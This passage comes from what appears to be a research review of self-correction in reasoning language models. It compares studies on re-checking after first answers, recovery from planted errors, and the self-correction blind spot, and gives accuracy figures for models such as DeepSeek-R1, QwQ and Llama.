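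A more direct test varied the share of training chains that contained a successful correction from 0 to 100 per cent. After a wrong answer, the next stated answer was right about 5 per cent of the time for Llama and 4 per cent for Qwen, with no consistent difference between training mixes. Like the fine-tuning experiments that preceded SCoRe, this suggests that training on examples of corrections does not teach a model to make them.

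Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning when they compared two published models with their versions from before that training. The smaller model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, while its gain from re-checks grew by 0.1 points. For the larger model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Neither model was rewarded for revision, so the result applies to ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers and does not contradict SCoRe.

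### Do re-checks do harm?

Two later papers report less encouraging results. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution in a chain with the solutions that followed, using Qwen3 models and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Of the chains with at least one wrong solution, 13.0 to 21.2 per cent had a right first solution followed by a wrong one, and 0.9 to 7.1 per cent had a wrong first solution followed by a right one.

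The first range is a share of the chains that did not stay right throughout, not of all the right first answers. If 300 chains stayed right throughout and 100 did not, a figure of 21 per cent would mean that re-checking spoiled 21 of 321 right first answers, or about 7 per cent. The low rescue rate is more reliable, and it implies that later solutions corrected only about 1 to 8 per cent of wrong first ones. Kang and colleagues found a small net gain where these figures imply a net loss, perhaps because they scored the final answer. A chain can reach a wrong solution after a right one and still return to the right one before it ends.

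*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models rarely change direction in the middle of reasoning, and that accuracy is generally lower when they do. This is weak evidence that changing direction lowers accuracy, because a model is more likely to change direction on a problem it is already getting wrong.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, classified the models' reasoning steps. DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ's checks corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the same reasoning to find errors, and few analyzed why an attempt had failed.

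The researchers then took 62 chains in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each chain after that answer and prompted the model to identify the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases. This shows that the models could often solve these problems, but not that the deeper reflection was responsible, because a plain retry from the same point might also have solved many of them. Every case also began with a wrong answer, so the test could not measure how often the prompt would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

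### Repeating the same fault

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) included a plain retry in an experiment with a more open-ended task. They asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test. In the best-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a question already used in the test.

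The models produced four questions at a time, and three language models judged them. For each rejected question, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. In a comparison condition, it replaced the rejected question without the explanation or advice. Accepted questions stayed accepted, so, as with Ver@2, the score could not fall.

The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0 to 44.1 per cent. If every question had the same chance of success, an independent second try would have raised it to 0.230 + 0.770 × 0.230, or 40.7 per cent, so retrying without reflection could explain most of the gain. The plain retry did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, did better on average, but its advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

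When a retry failed, it broke the same rule as before 85 per cent of the time. If the failures had been random, with the same mix of faults, about 75 per cent would have matched. Some of the models had therefore described a fault and then repeated it.

Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mostly from chance, though one of their two versions of the task supports this better than the other. When the models had to invent questions, the share of valid ones rose from 17.2 to 28.1 per cent, less than the 31.4 per cent expected from independent tries. When they had to find existing trick questions from outside the test, it rose from 28.9 to 60.2 per cent, well above the expected 49.4 per cent. In that version, learning that a question was already in the test ruled out one of a limited number of well-known candidates. The judges' verdicts also agreed only moderately with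 those of human readers.

### Recovering from a planted error

Other experiments seem to show that models correct themselves well. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution and a second model planted an error in them, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The first model then continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

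In one case, the problem gave overtime pay as 1.2 times the normal rate, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the wrong overtime rate, then identified the mismatch with the problem and corrected the rate. The table shows accuracy for four of the seven models, in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH500, no planted error | MATH500, planted error |
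|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely. Llama, which was not trained as a reasoning model, solved about half the problems, while the smallest models usually continued from the error to a wrong answer. QwQ's recovery depended on the style of the text before the error. When another model had written that text, QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 24.0 per cent.

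A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without correcting the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in solutions that Gemma-2 9B had originally got right. On GSM8K, the model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and openly corrected it in 1.6 per cent. In the other 94.5 per cent, it continued as if the error were not there. On harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error in 40.9 per cent of cases.

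These results differ sharply from those of Silver and colleagues, who found that the larger Gemma 2 27B scored only 12.1 per cent on GSM8K after a planted error. Jia and Mu kept only problems the model had solved, but this explains little of the gap, because Gemma 2 27B solved 90.8 per cent of GSM8K without a planted error. How the error is planted probably matters more. A changed number may have no effect if the model calculates from the original problem, whereas a consistently altered solution carries the error forward.

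It is also hard to tell whether a model has corrected an error or ignored it. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify the recoveries, and changing that model's instructions raised the share labelled as ignoring the error from 4 to 89 per cent. Human readers often saw no correction where the original labels had recorded one.

### Why both findings can hold

A planted error often contradicts something stated plainly in the text. Llama, for example, could find the wrong overtime rate just by comparing its working with the problem. A model's own error is more likely to come from a misunderstanding, which can also make the model miss the error when it checks its answer. Planted errors also appear in problems the model can usually solve, while its own errors occur mostly in problems it can't. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may have been easier to detect than natural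 ones.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to recognise and correct planted errors. The skill carried over poorly to the models' own errors, even when the planted errors were similar. When a model did notice its own error, it often repeated it in the correction.

In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models corrected errors attributed to someone else but often missed the same errors in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5 per cent for this "blind spot" across fourteen open models, and a reduction of 89.3 per cent when the word "Wait" was added. The models could therefore recognise many of these errors but did not look for them unprompted. A full test would also add "Wait" after right answers and count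 how many the model then changes to wrong ones.

The remaining difference is timing. Silver and colleagues planted errors near the start of a solution, usually before the model had stated an answer, while Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after the first stated answer. A model might make one error in each of 30 solutions out of 100, fix 20 of them before stating an answer and fix one more afterwards. It would have corrected 21 of its 30 errors, but its first answers would be 90 per cent accurate and re-checking would add only one point. Correcting errors well early on leaves fewer to fix later, and those that remain are the hardest to find.

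Jiang and colleagues inserted a message telling Qwen3-8B that there was an error in its early reasoning. While the model was still on its first solution, it corrected the error 67.1 per cent of the time. In later solutions, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time, and mostly changed the wording while keeping the faulty logic.

The finding that reinforcement learning mainly improves first answers does not show how it improves them. The model may make fewer mistakes, or it may correct more of them before it answers. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to find and score corrections to intermediate steps, which is harder than comparing stated answers.

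There is little evidence on newer models. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on MiniMax-M2, which reached 94 per cent accuracy and wrote reasoning chains about three times as long as DeepSeek-R1's. Unlike in the older models, more self-checking was associated with correct answers, although the model still seldom looked for the cause of an error. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive puzzles that they had to solve from what was on the screen. Models that started with a wrong belief about a puzzle switched to the right one in 6.5 per cent of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that they could no longer win, which is a form of outside feedback even though nobody told them they were wrong.

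Most of these studies use open models because counting re-checks requires the full chain of thought, which is often unavailable for closed models. Most of the comparisons at the start of this section need only the answers and the number of tokens used, so researchers could run them on closed models too. The exception is the comparison with single-attempt training, which requires training the model.
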